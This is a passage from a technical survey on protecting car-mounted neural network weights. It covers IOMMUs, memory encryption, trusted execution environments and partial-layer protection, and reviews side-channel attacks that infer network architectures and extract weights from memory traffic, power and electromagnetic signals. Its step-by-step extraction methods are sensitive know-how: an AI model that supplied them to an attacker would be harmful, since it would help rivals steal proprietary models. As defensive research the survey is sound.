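The usual defence is an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU. It checks every address that a device requests and blocks access to any that the operating system has not approved. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani et al., 2024) describes how the system approves a region before a transfer and withdraws the approval afterwards. Some systems delay the withdrawal to save time, which leaves the device with access it should no longer have. The checks also reduce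 throughput when a device makes many transfers. This reduction should be smaller for weights than for most data, because weights stay at the same addresses for the whole drive and need only one approval.

An IOMMU that treats the accelerator as a single device does not isolate the apps using it from one another. Danduri proposed that either the driver check the addresses in every command or the main processor confirm them at the accelerator's request. Driver checks would probably require manufacturers to open the closed-source code that builds the commands. In a simulation by Danduri and Machiry, a defence that validates requests on demand increased running time by about 15%. That overhead would slow a fully occupied accelerator from 30 images per second to 26.

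The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack called GPUBreach that works even with the IOMMU switched on. An ordinary program flips bits in a GPU's GDDR6 memory to corrupt the GPU's address tables, which lets the program read and write any of the GPU's memory. It then exploits mistakes in NVIDIA's driver to gain administrator rights on the main processor. A manufacturer therefore has to keep the driver free of exploitable mistakes as well as configure the IOMMU correctly. Jetson AGX Orin has a different type of memory, so the result does not show that Orin is vulnerable.

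### Encrypting memory

If the weights remain encrypted in DRAM and a circuit decrypts them only as they enter the accelerator, an attacker who reads the memory chips, probes the connection or controls the operating system gets unreadable data. Naskar's proposed design, Tessera, does this in blocks of 64 bytes. For a block M at address a, the stored version is

C = M ⊕ E(K, N, a/64).

Here K is the key, N is a number unique to the model, and E is the AES cipher, which turns its inputs into bits that look random. The operation ⊕ flips each bit of M where the corresponding bit of the cipher's output is 1, and repeating it recovers M. The accelerator already has the address, so it can calculate the cipher's output while it waits for DRAM.

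Leaving out the address would let an attacker recover weights without the key. Suppose the weight 95, which is 01011111 in binary, and a weight of zero are both XORed with the same bits, 11001010. The stored values are then 10010101 and 11001010, and XORing them with each other gives 01011111, the original weight. This is a practical concern because pruned networks contain many zeros. Naskar's formula also needs a small addition, because AES produces 16 bytes at a time and each of a block's four parts needs its own input.

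Naskar measured the delays on existing hardware, using ordinary processors in place of the decryption circuit. On Jetson AGX Orin, generating the bits for one block took 12.1 nanoseconds, while a DRAM access took 38.7. From these delays, Naskar projects a bandwidth loss of 1.6% at about 22 GB per second, but nobody has built the chip. At Thor's 273 GB per second, a circuit that processes 16 bytes per cycle at 1 GHz would need about 17 copies working in parallel, so the main drawback may be the chip area they take up rather than lost speed.

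Tessera's advantage over existing products is also smaller than Naskar suggests. Naskar claims that commercial memory encryption has to fetch a whole 4,096-byte page to decrypt a small piece of it, which multiplies memory traffic by up to 32. AMD's and Intel's processors can select which data to encrypt page by page, but their memory controllers decrypt it in much smaller blocks.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. With the method above, flipping a stored bit also flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, and the accelerator cannot detect the change. An integrity check uses a secret key to calculate a short code for each block, which the accelerator recalculates before using the weights. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) identifies the extra latency and memory traffic from such security data as a central problem. An 8-byte code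 for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to both storage and traffic. On Thor, reading a 30 GB model would then take about 124 milliseconds instead of 110. One code for every 4,096 bytes adds only 0.2%, but the accelerator has to fetch all 4,096 bytes before it can check any of them.

The codes must also cover a version number, or an attacker could restore an old block along with its still-valid code. Weights change only with an update, so one number per release is enough for them. Activations change with every image and need more elaborate version tracking. A manufacturer worried only about theft could omit the integrity checks, but one worried about altered driving behaviour should keep them. Neither kind of encryption hides the order of memory accesses, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that this order can expose an encrypted model.

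### Clearing memory

Won and colleagues suggest overwriting memory at every start, before any replaceable program can read it. Overwriting all 64 GB of Thor's memory would take about a quarter of a second at full bandwidth. Clearing memory at shutdown is less reliable because an attacker can cut the power first. Neither method stops an attacker who reads the chips without restarting the computer, so encryption is the stronger protection if the hardware supports it.

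The accelerator's internal memory needs clearing too, because it holds decrypted weights even when DRAM does not. Tessera includes a circuit that erases this memory whenever another program takes over the accelerator. Naskar calculates that a switch would take 5.7 microseconds on Orin, so even 30 switches per second would use less than 0.02% of the accelerator's time.

### Trusted execution environments that include the accelerator

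A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents other software from accessing a protected program's memory. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm processors, typically has only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory and no access to the accelerator. A large driving network would not fit in that memory and would run too slowly without the accelerator.

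ASGARD avoids this problem on a Rockchip SoC by running the network in a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A small trusted program, the hypervisor, assigns the NPU to this machine and configures the IOMMU so that the main operating system cannot use the NPU to read the weights. The NPU maker's driver runs unmodified inside the virtual machine.

The main risk to speed came from operations that the NPU does not support. Each one interrupts the NPU, and execution has to leave the protected machine while the main operating system handles the interruption. Moon and colleagues rearranged the work to avoid most of these exits. In their best case, an object-detection network needed 2 exits instead of 13 and ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version. The protected machine's software image took up 17.4 MB. These figures are encouraging for a car,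 but they come from a general-purpose chip and much smaller networks than XPeng's or Tesla's.

Naskar objects that a TEE with reserved memory leaves less memory for everything else. On a phone with 8 GB, 2 GB is a lot to set aside for an occasional task. The objection is weaker for a car, where the driving network needs its memory throughout the journey anyway. Carmakers may have more trouble keeping several suppliers' networks apart, each in its own protected environment. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of defences, covers work that addresses attacks between such environments.

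ASGARD does not protect against hardware tampering, so anyone who can reach the DRAM chips can read the weights in them. Commercial accelerators have a similar gap, because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI systems against highly capable attackers. The standard also notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the main processor. Thor has a Blackwell GPU, but its protections may differ from those of the data-centre products. To protect its weights from a rival with a laboratory, a carmaker needs both isolation and memory encryption, and has to ask for them while the supplier is still designing the chip.

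### Protecting only some layers

When the TEE cannot use the accelerator, a developer can put a few layers inside it and run the rest in ordinary memory. Moon and colleagues describe DarkneTZ, a system that protects the last layers because they reveal the most about whether a particular example was in the training data. This makes sense for privacy, but it leaves the earlier layers open to copying. With 32 MB of protected memory, a developer could shield only about 1.5% of Li Auto's 2.2 GB model.

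Other systems disguise the weights before giving them to the accelerator. In a simple version, the TEE multiplies each row of a layer's weights by a secret number and shuffles the rows. The accelerator calculates with the disguised weights, and the TEE reverses the changes in the result before applying the non-linear function. The accelerator still does most of the arithmetic, but every layer requires a switch into the TEE and back. Moon and colleagues say such systems are slow because of these switches and the work of disguising and restoring data. The disguise may also be weak, because the weights within a row keep their proportions. If the developer started from a public model and changed it only slightly, an attacker could match the disguised rows to the public ones.

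Exposed layers make it much easier to rebuild the hidden ones. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested existing ways of dividing networks and found them vulnerable to model stealing. The attacker in these tests copies the exposed weights, fills the gaps with weights from a public model and trains the result on the protected network's outputs. The safest division with an acceptable loss of speed varied between networks and datasets, so a developer could not rely on a fixed rule such as protecting the last three layers.

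The cold-boot experiments also show how useful incomplete weights can be. When Won and colleagues retrained one network using only its architecture and 10% of the original training images, it lost 34% of its accuracy. Starting from damaged weights and using the same number of images, they reduced the accuracy loss to 3.6%. Part of the improvement came from the original network's outputs, which they used only with the damaged weights.

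Zhang and colleagues recommend deciding what to hide before training. The developer keeps a public model unchanged, trains small private additions to it and puts only those additions in the TEE, so the exposed weights are already public. This could suit a carmaker that builds on a public model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, if the licence allows it. A carmaker that trains its whole network on its own recordings has no public part to expose, so it needs a TEE that includes the accelerator.

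## How hardware reveals a network's architecture

Encrypting a network's weights does not hide how long each layer takes to run, how much data it fetches or how much power it draws. An attacker can use these measurements to work out the layers without decrypting anything.

Recovering a network's architecture is usually the first step towards recovering its weights through a side channel. To test a guess for one weight, the attacker has to predict a number that the chip calculates with it, which requires knowing which inputs the weight multiplies and when. The architecture is also useful without the weights. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), researchers reconstructed networks from a GPU's memory traffic and used the results to design adversarial examples. Knowing the architecture improved their success rate by 50.4%.

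### Why layers look different

A convolution might take as input a grid of 56 by 56 positions, with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position, and produce an output with 128 channels. Each output channel needs its own filter, a block of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights that the accelerator slides across the input grid. The layer therefore has 128 × 576 = 73,728 weights. If the output grid is also 56 by 56, the accelerator uses every weight at 3,136 positions, for a total of about 231 million multiplications.

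A fully connected layer with 576 inputs and 128 outputs also has 73,728 weights, but it uses each one only once per image. The hardware fetches the same number of weights for both layers, but the convolution keeps the multipliers busy for much longer. A pooling layer, which shrinks the grid by taking the largest or average value in each small area, has no weights and requires little arithmetic.

### Memory accesses that encryption leaves visible

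If a convolutional layer has 73,728 weights of 8 bits each, the accelerator can fetch them in 1,152 reads of 64 bytes. Someone recording the traffic between the DRAM and the SoC can count these reads even if the data is encrypted, because the memory chip must receive a block's address before it can return the block. The observer can also use the addresses to tell weights from activations. During inference, the accelerator reads weights but doesn't write them, whereas it writes a layer's output to memory and then reads it back as the next layer's input. The first time it reads back an output shows where the next layer begins.

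Suppose the attacker already knows the size of the input from the previous layer. If the filters are R positions wide and high and there are F of them, then R² × 64 × F = 73,728, so R² × F = 1,152. Eight combinations of whole numbers fit. The attacker also counts 6,272 writes of 64 bytes, so the output has 401,408 values. Dividing this by the number of filters gives the number of positions in the output grid:

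| Filter size | Number of filters | Output positions | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1,152 | 348.4 | No, not a whole number |
| 2 × 2 | 288 | 1,393.8 | No, not a whole number |
| 3 × 3 | 128 | 3,136 (56 × 56) | Yes |
| 4 × 4 | 72 | 5,575.1 | No, not a whole number |
| 6 × 6 | 32 | 12,544 (112 × 112) | No, grid too large |
| 8 × 8 | 18 | 22,300.4 | No, not a whole number |
| 12 × 12 | 8 | 50,176 (224 × 224) | No, grid too large |
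| 24 × 24 | 2 | 200,704 (448 × 448) | No, grid too large |

An ordinary convolution cannot turn a 56 by 56 grid into a grid of 112 by 112 or larger, so only the correct shape remains. A fully connected layer does not fit either, because it would need at least one weight for each of the 200,704 input values.

More than one layer can fit the same counts. If the 3 by 3 filters move two positions at a time (a stride of 2), the output shrinks to 28 by 28 positions, or 100,352 values. A layer with 32 filters of 6 by 6 and a stride of 1 then fits too, if it adds five rows and columns of padding around the grid. It has the same number of weights because each filter is four times as large and there are a quarter as many filters. Run time can distinguish the two layers if the accelerator spends most of its time on arithmetic rather than waiting for memory, because the 6 by 6 version needs about 231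 million multiplications and the 3 by 3 version about 58 million.

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) used memory accesses and timing to infer a network's architecture even when the data was encrypted. They built their own accelerator for the experiment and added a circuit to record the accesses. They narrowed AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with eight layers with weights, to 24 possible structures. An attacker can train each candidate briefly and discard those that learn poorly.

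In the same year, *Cache Telepathy* (2018) applied a related idea to ordinary processors, where software turns layers into matrix multiplications. The number and size of these multiplications depend on the network's architecture. A program sharing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, could observe the multiplications by timing its own memory accesses. For VGG, another image-recognition network, this cut the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. In a car, a malicious app might try this on a network that runs on the main processors, but a network on a separate accelerator would require a different method.

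Some accelerators store only non-zero values, so the amount of traffic no longer directly reveals a layer's size. However, storing values this way may itself leak information. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack that uses the edges of the image, where part of each filter extends past the border. The number of non-zero outputs there differs from the number in the middle, and the difference reveals the filter's size.

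### Counting reads inside the accelerator

An attacker who can observe traffic inside the accelerator can infer the architecture more precisely. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) studies chips made of many small processing elements that pass data directly to their neighbours. This saves energy because the chip fetches a value once and reuses it, in a pattern that depends on the layer's shape.

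They illustrate the method with AlexNet's second convolution, which reads 614,400 weights and has 96 input channels. Dividing the weights by the channels gives R² × F = 6,400, and they list nine combinations of filter size (R) and number of filters (F). The simulated accelerator has four rows of 12 processing elements, and each row loads 10 weights in the first clock cycle. Because this accelerator loads only complete rows of a filter, the filter width must divide 10, which rules out widths of 4 and 8.

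In the second cycle, the accelerator fetches only two new inputs and reuses the other eight. The number of new inputs depends on the stride. A filter 2 positions wide would need a fractional stride, and filters 10 or more positions wide would need fractional padding, both of which are impossible. That leaves 256 filters of 5 by 5, which produce 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 output values, the same number the researchers derived from the traffic.

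Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single, correct structure for each of four networks: AlexNet, LeNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, an object detector. They did this on six simulated accelerators and on two small versions they built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

The improvement from 24 candidates to one depended on recording circuits that the researchers built into the FPGA design. That kind of access is hard to get in a car. An attacker with a finished vehicle computer would have to open the chip and probe its internal connections, or take over software that can read suitable performance counters. They would also need to know how the accelerator distributes its work, which is public for some research designs but not for Tesla's or XPeng's chips. For a manufacturer, traffic between the DRAM and the SoC is the more realistic concern.

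### Template matching on Google's Edge TPU

An attacker may not need to see memory accesses if the accelerator's electromagnetic signal is clear enough. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered network architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator whose internal design is secret. They removed the cooling parts from a development board, placed a probe over the accelerator and recorded its signal while it ran a network.

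They then compared this trace with templates, which are traces of layers with known settings. To make each template, they built a network with a chosen first layer, ran it on the same device and recorded the signal. They slid each template along the target's trace and calculated the correlation at every position. A correlation of 1 means two curves have the same shape, even if one is taller. For example, a target section of (2, 6, 4, 8) has a correlation of 1 with the template (1, 3, 2, 4) but only 0.8 with (1, 2, 3, 4). The template with the highest correlation showed the layer's settings, and the position of the match showed where the layer began.

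The researchers considered 5,528 configurations per layer:

| Layer type | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5,000 |
| Convolution | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately | 48 |
| Pooling | 48 |

Templates for the second layer depend on the first. A pooling layer that follows 8 filters has less data to process than the same pooling layer after 32 filters, so its signal looks different. An attacker who prepared templates for every complete network would need K^N of them, where K is the number of configurations per layer and N is the number of layers. That is about 31 million templates for two layers and roughly 10¹⁰⁵ for 28 layers.

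Kurian and colleagues avoided this by working from front to back. The first part of a trace depends only on the first layer, so they found its settings by testing K templates. They then fixed that layer and built K new templates with different second layers behind it. The total is N × K templates, or about 155,000 for 28 layers. Each layer took about three hours, so 28 layers take three and a half days, and the largest network they tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

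The list of convolutions is short because it includes only filter counts that are powers of two, from 8 to 2,048. It therefore omits AlexNet's first layer, which has 96 filters. The researchers point out that an attacker can extend the list. Including every whole number in that range would raise the total to about 103,000 configurations, which would take about 56 hours per layer at the same speed. Using multiples of 8 would be a sensible compromise, taking around nine hours.

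### What 99.91% accuracy means

The team tested 18 publicly available networks with 28 to 242 layers and reported that they identified an average of 99.91% of layer settings correctly. They made no mistakes on 14 of the networks, and the errors on the other four were small. In one, they identified a fully connected layer with 965 outputs as having 963.

The attack recovered no weights, which Kurian and colleagues list as a limitation. An attacker who has copied the layers must still train the network, or find the weights another way, before it can recognise a pedestrian. Press reports made the result sound like the theft of a working model. SciTechDaily wrote that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", and Nelson wrote in Dark Reading that an attacker with no prior information could essentially steal a model.

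Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which software framework the device uses, can run other networks on the device and can choose the input data. The attacker doesn't need to know how the compiler works internally or see the network's output.

The accuracy figure also leaves out part of the architecture. Many networks contain shortcuts that carry one layer's output past several others to a later layer, which adds it to their output or joins the two. The researchers could see in the trace that an addition took place, but not which earlier layer supplied the second input. They could find the source of an addition by setting the weights of possible source layers to zero in the target network and watching for a weaker signal, but an attacker who could edit the weights this freely would probably not need the attack. This technique failed for layers that join their inputs. The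 researchers therefore assumed in their tests that the attacker guesses the connections correctly, and 17 of the 18 networks contained shortcuts. Wrong guesses did not stop the attack from identifying later layers, and someone familiar with common designs could probably guess many of the connections.

### Power and timing on NVIDIA's open accelerator

Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, studied NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA published and also uses in its Jetson Xavier boards. They took their measurements from the smallest version of NVDLA on an FPGA board, not from a Xavier. They ran it at 50 MHz and recorded its power supply while Linux was running in the background.

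The traces reflected how NVDLA divides up a convolution. Gupta and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that the accelerator holds a few weights in place while a short run of inputs passes through, then loads the next weights. A larger filter needs more of these runs and takes longer. More padding also lengthens the calculation, while a larger stride shortens it.

The number of filters affected both the duration and the height of the signal. This version of NVDLA processes up to eight filters at once, so 20 filters take three batches of 8, 8 and 4. The number of batches gives a range for the number of filters, and the power drawn during the last batch indicates how many filters it contains. A fully connected layer with 500 outputs produced 62 long peaks of eight outputs each and a shorter peak for the remaining four.

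The researchers trained small neural networks to read these settings from the traces, using about 42 simple networks as examples. On LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, their accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the setting. The hardest setting to identify was whether a pooling layer took the maximum or the average, since the two traces looked the same to a person. Like TPUXtract, the attack did not recover weights.

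Gupta and colleagues expect the method to work on much larger networks because those networks have the same kinds of layer. That is plausible, but LeNet on a slow FPGA is an easy target. A faster accelerator gives the attacker less time to record each step, and one that processes more filters at once makes it harder to detect a difference of one filter.

Some common defences do not hide a network's architecture. Masking, which splits secret values into random shares, hides the numbers in a calculation but leaves the sequence of layers visible. Keeping all the weights inside the chip is not enough either. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) shows that power traces can reveal layer types, their order and filter sizes even on chips that do their arithmetic where the weights are stored, which leaves no weight reads to observe.

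### From test boards to vehicle computers

In the tests on the Edge TPU and NVDLA, the accelerators ran one network at a time. A car may run one network for lanes, another for pedestrians and a third for the driver's face. If these networks take turns on the accelerator, an attacker can try to separate their traces and analyse each one. If they run at the same time, for example on different cores of Tesla's AI4, their signals add together. Kurian and colleagues suggest running random extra work on the accelerator as a defence, but did not test it.

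A car's other computing work is less random than that. The same networks run again for each camera image, so an attacker can record many images and average the traces. Averaging 900 traces, which take half a minute to record at 30 images per second, reduces unrelated noise by a factor of 30, but it does not remove the signal from a second network that always runs at the same point in the cycle. In that case, the attacker would have to place a probe closer to one core or include both networks in the templates, which again requires much of the work of a joint search.

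An attacker who records memory addresses can more easily tell several networks apart, because each network's weights normally occupy their own part of DRAM. The attacker must still allow for weights that stay in the chip's internal memory and for layers that the compiler has combined. Mohammadi and colleagues note that compiler optimisation, scheduling and mixed numerical precision also make side-channel traces harder to interpret.

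Template matching is also harder in a production car, because secure boot should prevent the attacker from running thousands of test networks. The attacker could make the templates on a development board with the same chip, but they may match the car's measurements less closely. On AI4, an attacker could use the known voltage fault to start other software. But that fault also exposes the key to the encrypted weight file, which contains the architecture as well, so the attacker would have little reason to infer the architecture from measurements.

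Newer evidence indicates that full-sized GPUs also reveal a network's layers. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports on ModelSpy, which a team led by Han Jun of the South Korean university KAIST presented at a security conference in 2026. The researchers used an antenna to reconstruct a network's layers from a GPU's emissions, even through a wall, with 97.6% accuracy in the best case. This makes leakage from a vehicle's GPU more plausible, and a car's owner can put the antenna much closer.

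The largest gap in this research is the type of network studied. The attacks on the Edge TPU, NVDLA and dataflow accelerators all targeted convolutional networks, while XPeng's VLA and similar models probably rely heavily on transformers, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers among the subjects for future research. A transformer's architecture may be easier to work out in one respect, because it usually repeats the same block many times. An attacker who identifies one block could count the repetitions instead of analysing every layer.

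### When the architecture is already public

A carmaker that starts from a published network has much less architecture to hide, because the attacker only has to recognise which network it is. Several of the earlier attacks that Kurian and colleagues list, including one on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, could identify only networks the attacker already knew. This limitation, though serious for attacks on new designs, hardly matters when the network is a familiar one.

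Carmakers often change a published network, for instance by removing filters or adding outputs. An attacker can start with the published settings and search only where the trace does not match. The TPUXtract tests included a 75-layer version of ResNet-50. Checking the published settings for that network would take 75 templates, compared with about 415,000 for a full search.

An attacker gains nothing from using these methods on openpilot's network, because comma.ai publishes both its architecture and its weights. If a carmaker has trained a public architecture on its own recordings, the attacker can skip most of the steps in this section and try to extract the weights. Disguising the layers would then add little protection, so the carmaker should focus on securing the weights.

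## How power and electromagnetic signals reveal weights

An attacker who knows a network's architecture knows the order in which the chip multiplies inputs by weights, and can then use correlation analysis to find the weights one at a time. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the chip's power use would vary from image to image if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measured traces.

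Cryptographers developed this method to extract secret keys from smart cards and similar devices, where it works very well. But a typical key has 16 bytes, while even a small camera network has hundreds of thousands of weights. Researchers have recovered individual weights from real chips several times since 2019, but recovering a whole trained network this way has proved much harder than the early results suggested.

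### Testing one guess

A processor cannot add up hundreds of products in one step. It keeps a running total, or partial sum, and adds the products to it one or a few at a time. In the simplest case,

new sum = previous sum + w × x,

where x is an input and w is the weight that belongs to it. If the attacker knows the input and the previous sum, w is the only unknown. The attacker recovers the first weight, uses it to calculate the sum to which the chip adds the second product, and continues like this through the layer.

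The attacker also needs a rule for estimating power use from the numbers the hardware processes. One option is the Hamming weight, the count of ones in a number's binary form. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. Another is the Hamming distance, the count of bits that change when one number replaces another. Replacing 1 (001) with 4 (100) changes two bits. Flipping a bit takes a little energy, so the Hamming distance is a natural choice for a register where each partial sum overwrites the last.

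Suppose the weight is 3 and the inputs in four images are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, or 11, 110, 1001 and 1111 in binary, with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2 and 4. A weight of 6 would give 6, 12, 18 and 30, or 110, 1100, 10010 and 11110, which have the same Hamming weights. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so if the signal depends only on the number of ones in the product, more measurements can't distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6.

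A known previous sum of 1 solves the problem, because the chip now stores different sums for the two weights. Let the true weight be 3 and the measured signals 26, 34, 31 and 24 in arbitrary units:

| Guess | New sums | Hamming weights | Correlation with the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 7, 10, 16 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 7, 13, 19, 31 | 3, 3, 3, 5 | −0.69 |
| 7 | 8, 15, 22, 36 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.88 |

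The last column is Pearson's correlation coefficient. With h for the predicted Hamming weights, t for the measured signals, and h̄ and t̄ for their averages,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²).

For the guess of 3, this is 12.75 / √(2.75 × 62.75), or about 0.97. The guess of 7 gives a similar value, so an attacker would want more than four traces before choosing between them.

An attacker needs far more traces on a busy chip, because thousands of other circuits switch at the same time and weaken the correlation for the right guess. With N traces, an unrelated guess typically reaches a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. If the right guess reaches only 0.002, chance correlations are just as large after 250,000 traces. After 6.25 million traces, they shrink to about 0.0004, and the right guess stands out even among tens of thousands of unrelated ones.

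### Weights from microcontrollers

The first attack of this kind on neural networks was CSI NN in 2019. Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek recovered the layers and weights of small networks from the electromagnetic signals of microcontrollers, simple processors running at no more than 84 MHz. Such a chip performs one multiplication at a time, so little other activity obscures it in the recorded signal.

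Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) note in *Guess My Weight* that CSI NN assumed limited precision for floating-point weights. In October 2026, they reported recovering all 32 bits of one weight with a template attack, in which the attacker first measures how a device behaves with known weights. They recorded 50,000 traces of a microcontroller running a tiny network with known random weights. They sorted the traces by the Hamming weight of the first product and calculated the average signal for each group at five moments, along with the typical noise. To recover the unknown weight, they used each guess to assign every new trace to one of these groups, then chose the guess whose groups best matched the measured signals.

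A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the researchers searched in stages. They first tried 40,001 evenly spaced weights between −2 and 2, using only the upper 17 bits of each product. The six best candidates were the true weight of 1.43, a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, and its negative. The fractions were hard to rule out for the same reason 3 and 6 are hard to tell apart, since halving a floating-point number normally changes only its exponent, the part that sets its scale. The researchers then refined the six candidates and finally compared 22,550 exact values using all 32 bits of the product, which identified the correct weight.

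The attack succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more. It needed so few traces largely because the microcontroller ran at 7.37 MHz and carried out each floating-point multiplication in software, as a series of integer steps. As a result, the absolute correlation between the measured signal and the Hamming weight of the product reached 0.93. Fillo and colleagues recovered only the first of the network's 67 weights, and they used the same board for the templates and the attack, which an attacker could not do with a locked vehicle computer.

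### BarraCUDA on Jetson boards

A GPU runs hundreds of threads in parallel at a clock speed near 1 GHz. Physical side-channel attacks on GPUs had recovered only network architectures before BarraCUDA, in which Horvath and colleagues attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards and recovered weights as well.

The researchers started with a board whose weights they could set. NVIDIA does not document the order in which code compiled by TensorRT adds up products, so they disassembled the code to find out. They then varied one weight at a time and used a statistical test to find when it affected the signal. To attack the target network, they ran it on known inputs, recorded its electromagnetic signal near the power supply's capacitors, and calculated correlations at the moments they had found.

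| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | INT8 |
| Layers attacked | First two convolutions | First convolution |
| Recording the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Traces needed per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Alignment means shifting the traces so that the same calculation appears at the same point in each. It takes a long time because a GPU does not schedule its threads the same way every time. The recording times would not deter a rival's laboratory, because a vehicle computer that processes 30 images per second would produce 20 million traces in less than eight days.

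The difficulty of the INT8 attack depends on the number of channels in the input image, which matters for cars. The GPU multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the sum in a single instruction, so an attacker would normally have to guess four weights together, with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The test network took single-channel images, so three of the four places were empty and the attack had only 256 values to try. A colour image fills three places, which gives about 17 million combinations.

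An attacker can get around this by setting the unwanted inputs to zero. In the first layer, this requires only control of the image. In deeper layers, the attacker could wait for zeros, which ReLU produces often. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would have zeros at three chosen inputs, so collecting 300,000 usable traces would take 2.4 million recordings. Horvath and colleagues proposed this but did not carry it out.

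It is also unclear how much they recovered. Their results summary lists 9,564 parameters for the Jetson Nano, but the text describes extracting one kernel (a filter) from the first two layers, and the detailed results cover only a few individual weights. The network had the structure of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, but its weights were random rather than trained. They judged that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

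NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards. A carmaker cannot follow this advice, since it sells the board along with the car.

### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. Large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. These are harder to attack because they do more calculations at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this parallelism to help the attacker.

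The instruction that Horvath and colleagues studied multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. An attacker who predicts only one result has to treat the other 15 as noise. They instead predicted all 16 register changes and added up their Hamming distances. If the inputs vary independently and the remaining noise is the same, the predicted signal becomes four times as strong relative to that noise, which cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of about 16.

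The same weight also affects the trace at other moments, because a convolution applies each filter at many positions in the image. Combining three such moments made it possible to identify one weight after just over 10,000 traces.

The test used a Jetson Orin Nano with the GPU running at 920 MHz, compared with 625 MHz for BarraCUDA. The target was a network with two convolutional layers, and the method recovered all 288 INT8 weights of the first. In consecutive sentences, the paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 and 100,000, without explaining the difference. The larger number equals BarraCUDA's average for INT8 weights. If it is correct, the method improves on BarraCUDA by reaching the Tensor Cores at a higher clock speed, not by needing fewer traces.

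The attacker has to choose the inputs, as with BarraCUDA's INT8 attack on fully connected layers. Each result in the first layer depended on four weights, so Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero. In a car, this would mean replacing the camera's signal with artificial images. The researchers did not recover the second layer, whose inputs an attacker cannot set directly.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 100 cm from a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, with a sheet of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the true value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say the result proves that some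 information about weights reaches that far, but that exploiting it is not yet practical.

### A million weights at five minutes each

At BarraCUDA's speed of five minutes per INT8 weight, extracting a million weights would take about 9.5 years on one machine. Extracting Li Auto's vision-language model, which has 2.2 billion parameters, would take about 21,000 years. These figures cover only the analysis, because the attacker can reuse one set of recordings for many weights.

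Much of the analysis can run in parallel. The attacker can divide the guesses for one weight, or the traces, among several processors. The filters in a layer are independent, so each can go to a different machine. Within a filter, the attacker has to recover the weights one after another because each prediction depends on the previous sum. The attacker also has to recover the layers in order, because the outputs of one are the inputs of the next.

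Recovering the 73,728 weights of the convolution in the previous section would take 256 days on one machine. The convolution has 128 filters of 576 weights each, so 128 machines could finish in two days. Someone who needs a complete network could rent enough machines to recover it in a reasonable time, at least for a few million weights. Several vehicle computers of the same type could also record traces at the same time, although small differences between boards would make the recordings harder to combine.

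The five-minute figure also depends on how many traces and guesses the attacker has to process. An attack on a simulated network of about 11 million weights, described below, used 2,400 GPU hours to process 200,000 noise-free traces, or less than a second per weight. The number of traces therefore largely determines whether extraction is practical.

An attacker can also have far fewer weights to recover if the carmaker built its network on a public model. Horvath and colleagues point to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the public model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so only the additions need to be hidden. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical addition might have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. At five minutes per weight, recovering them would take 228 days on one machine.

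### Why trained networks are harder than ciphers

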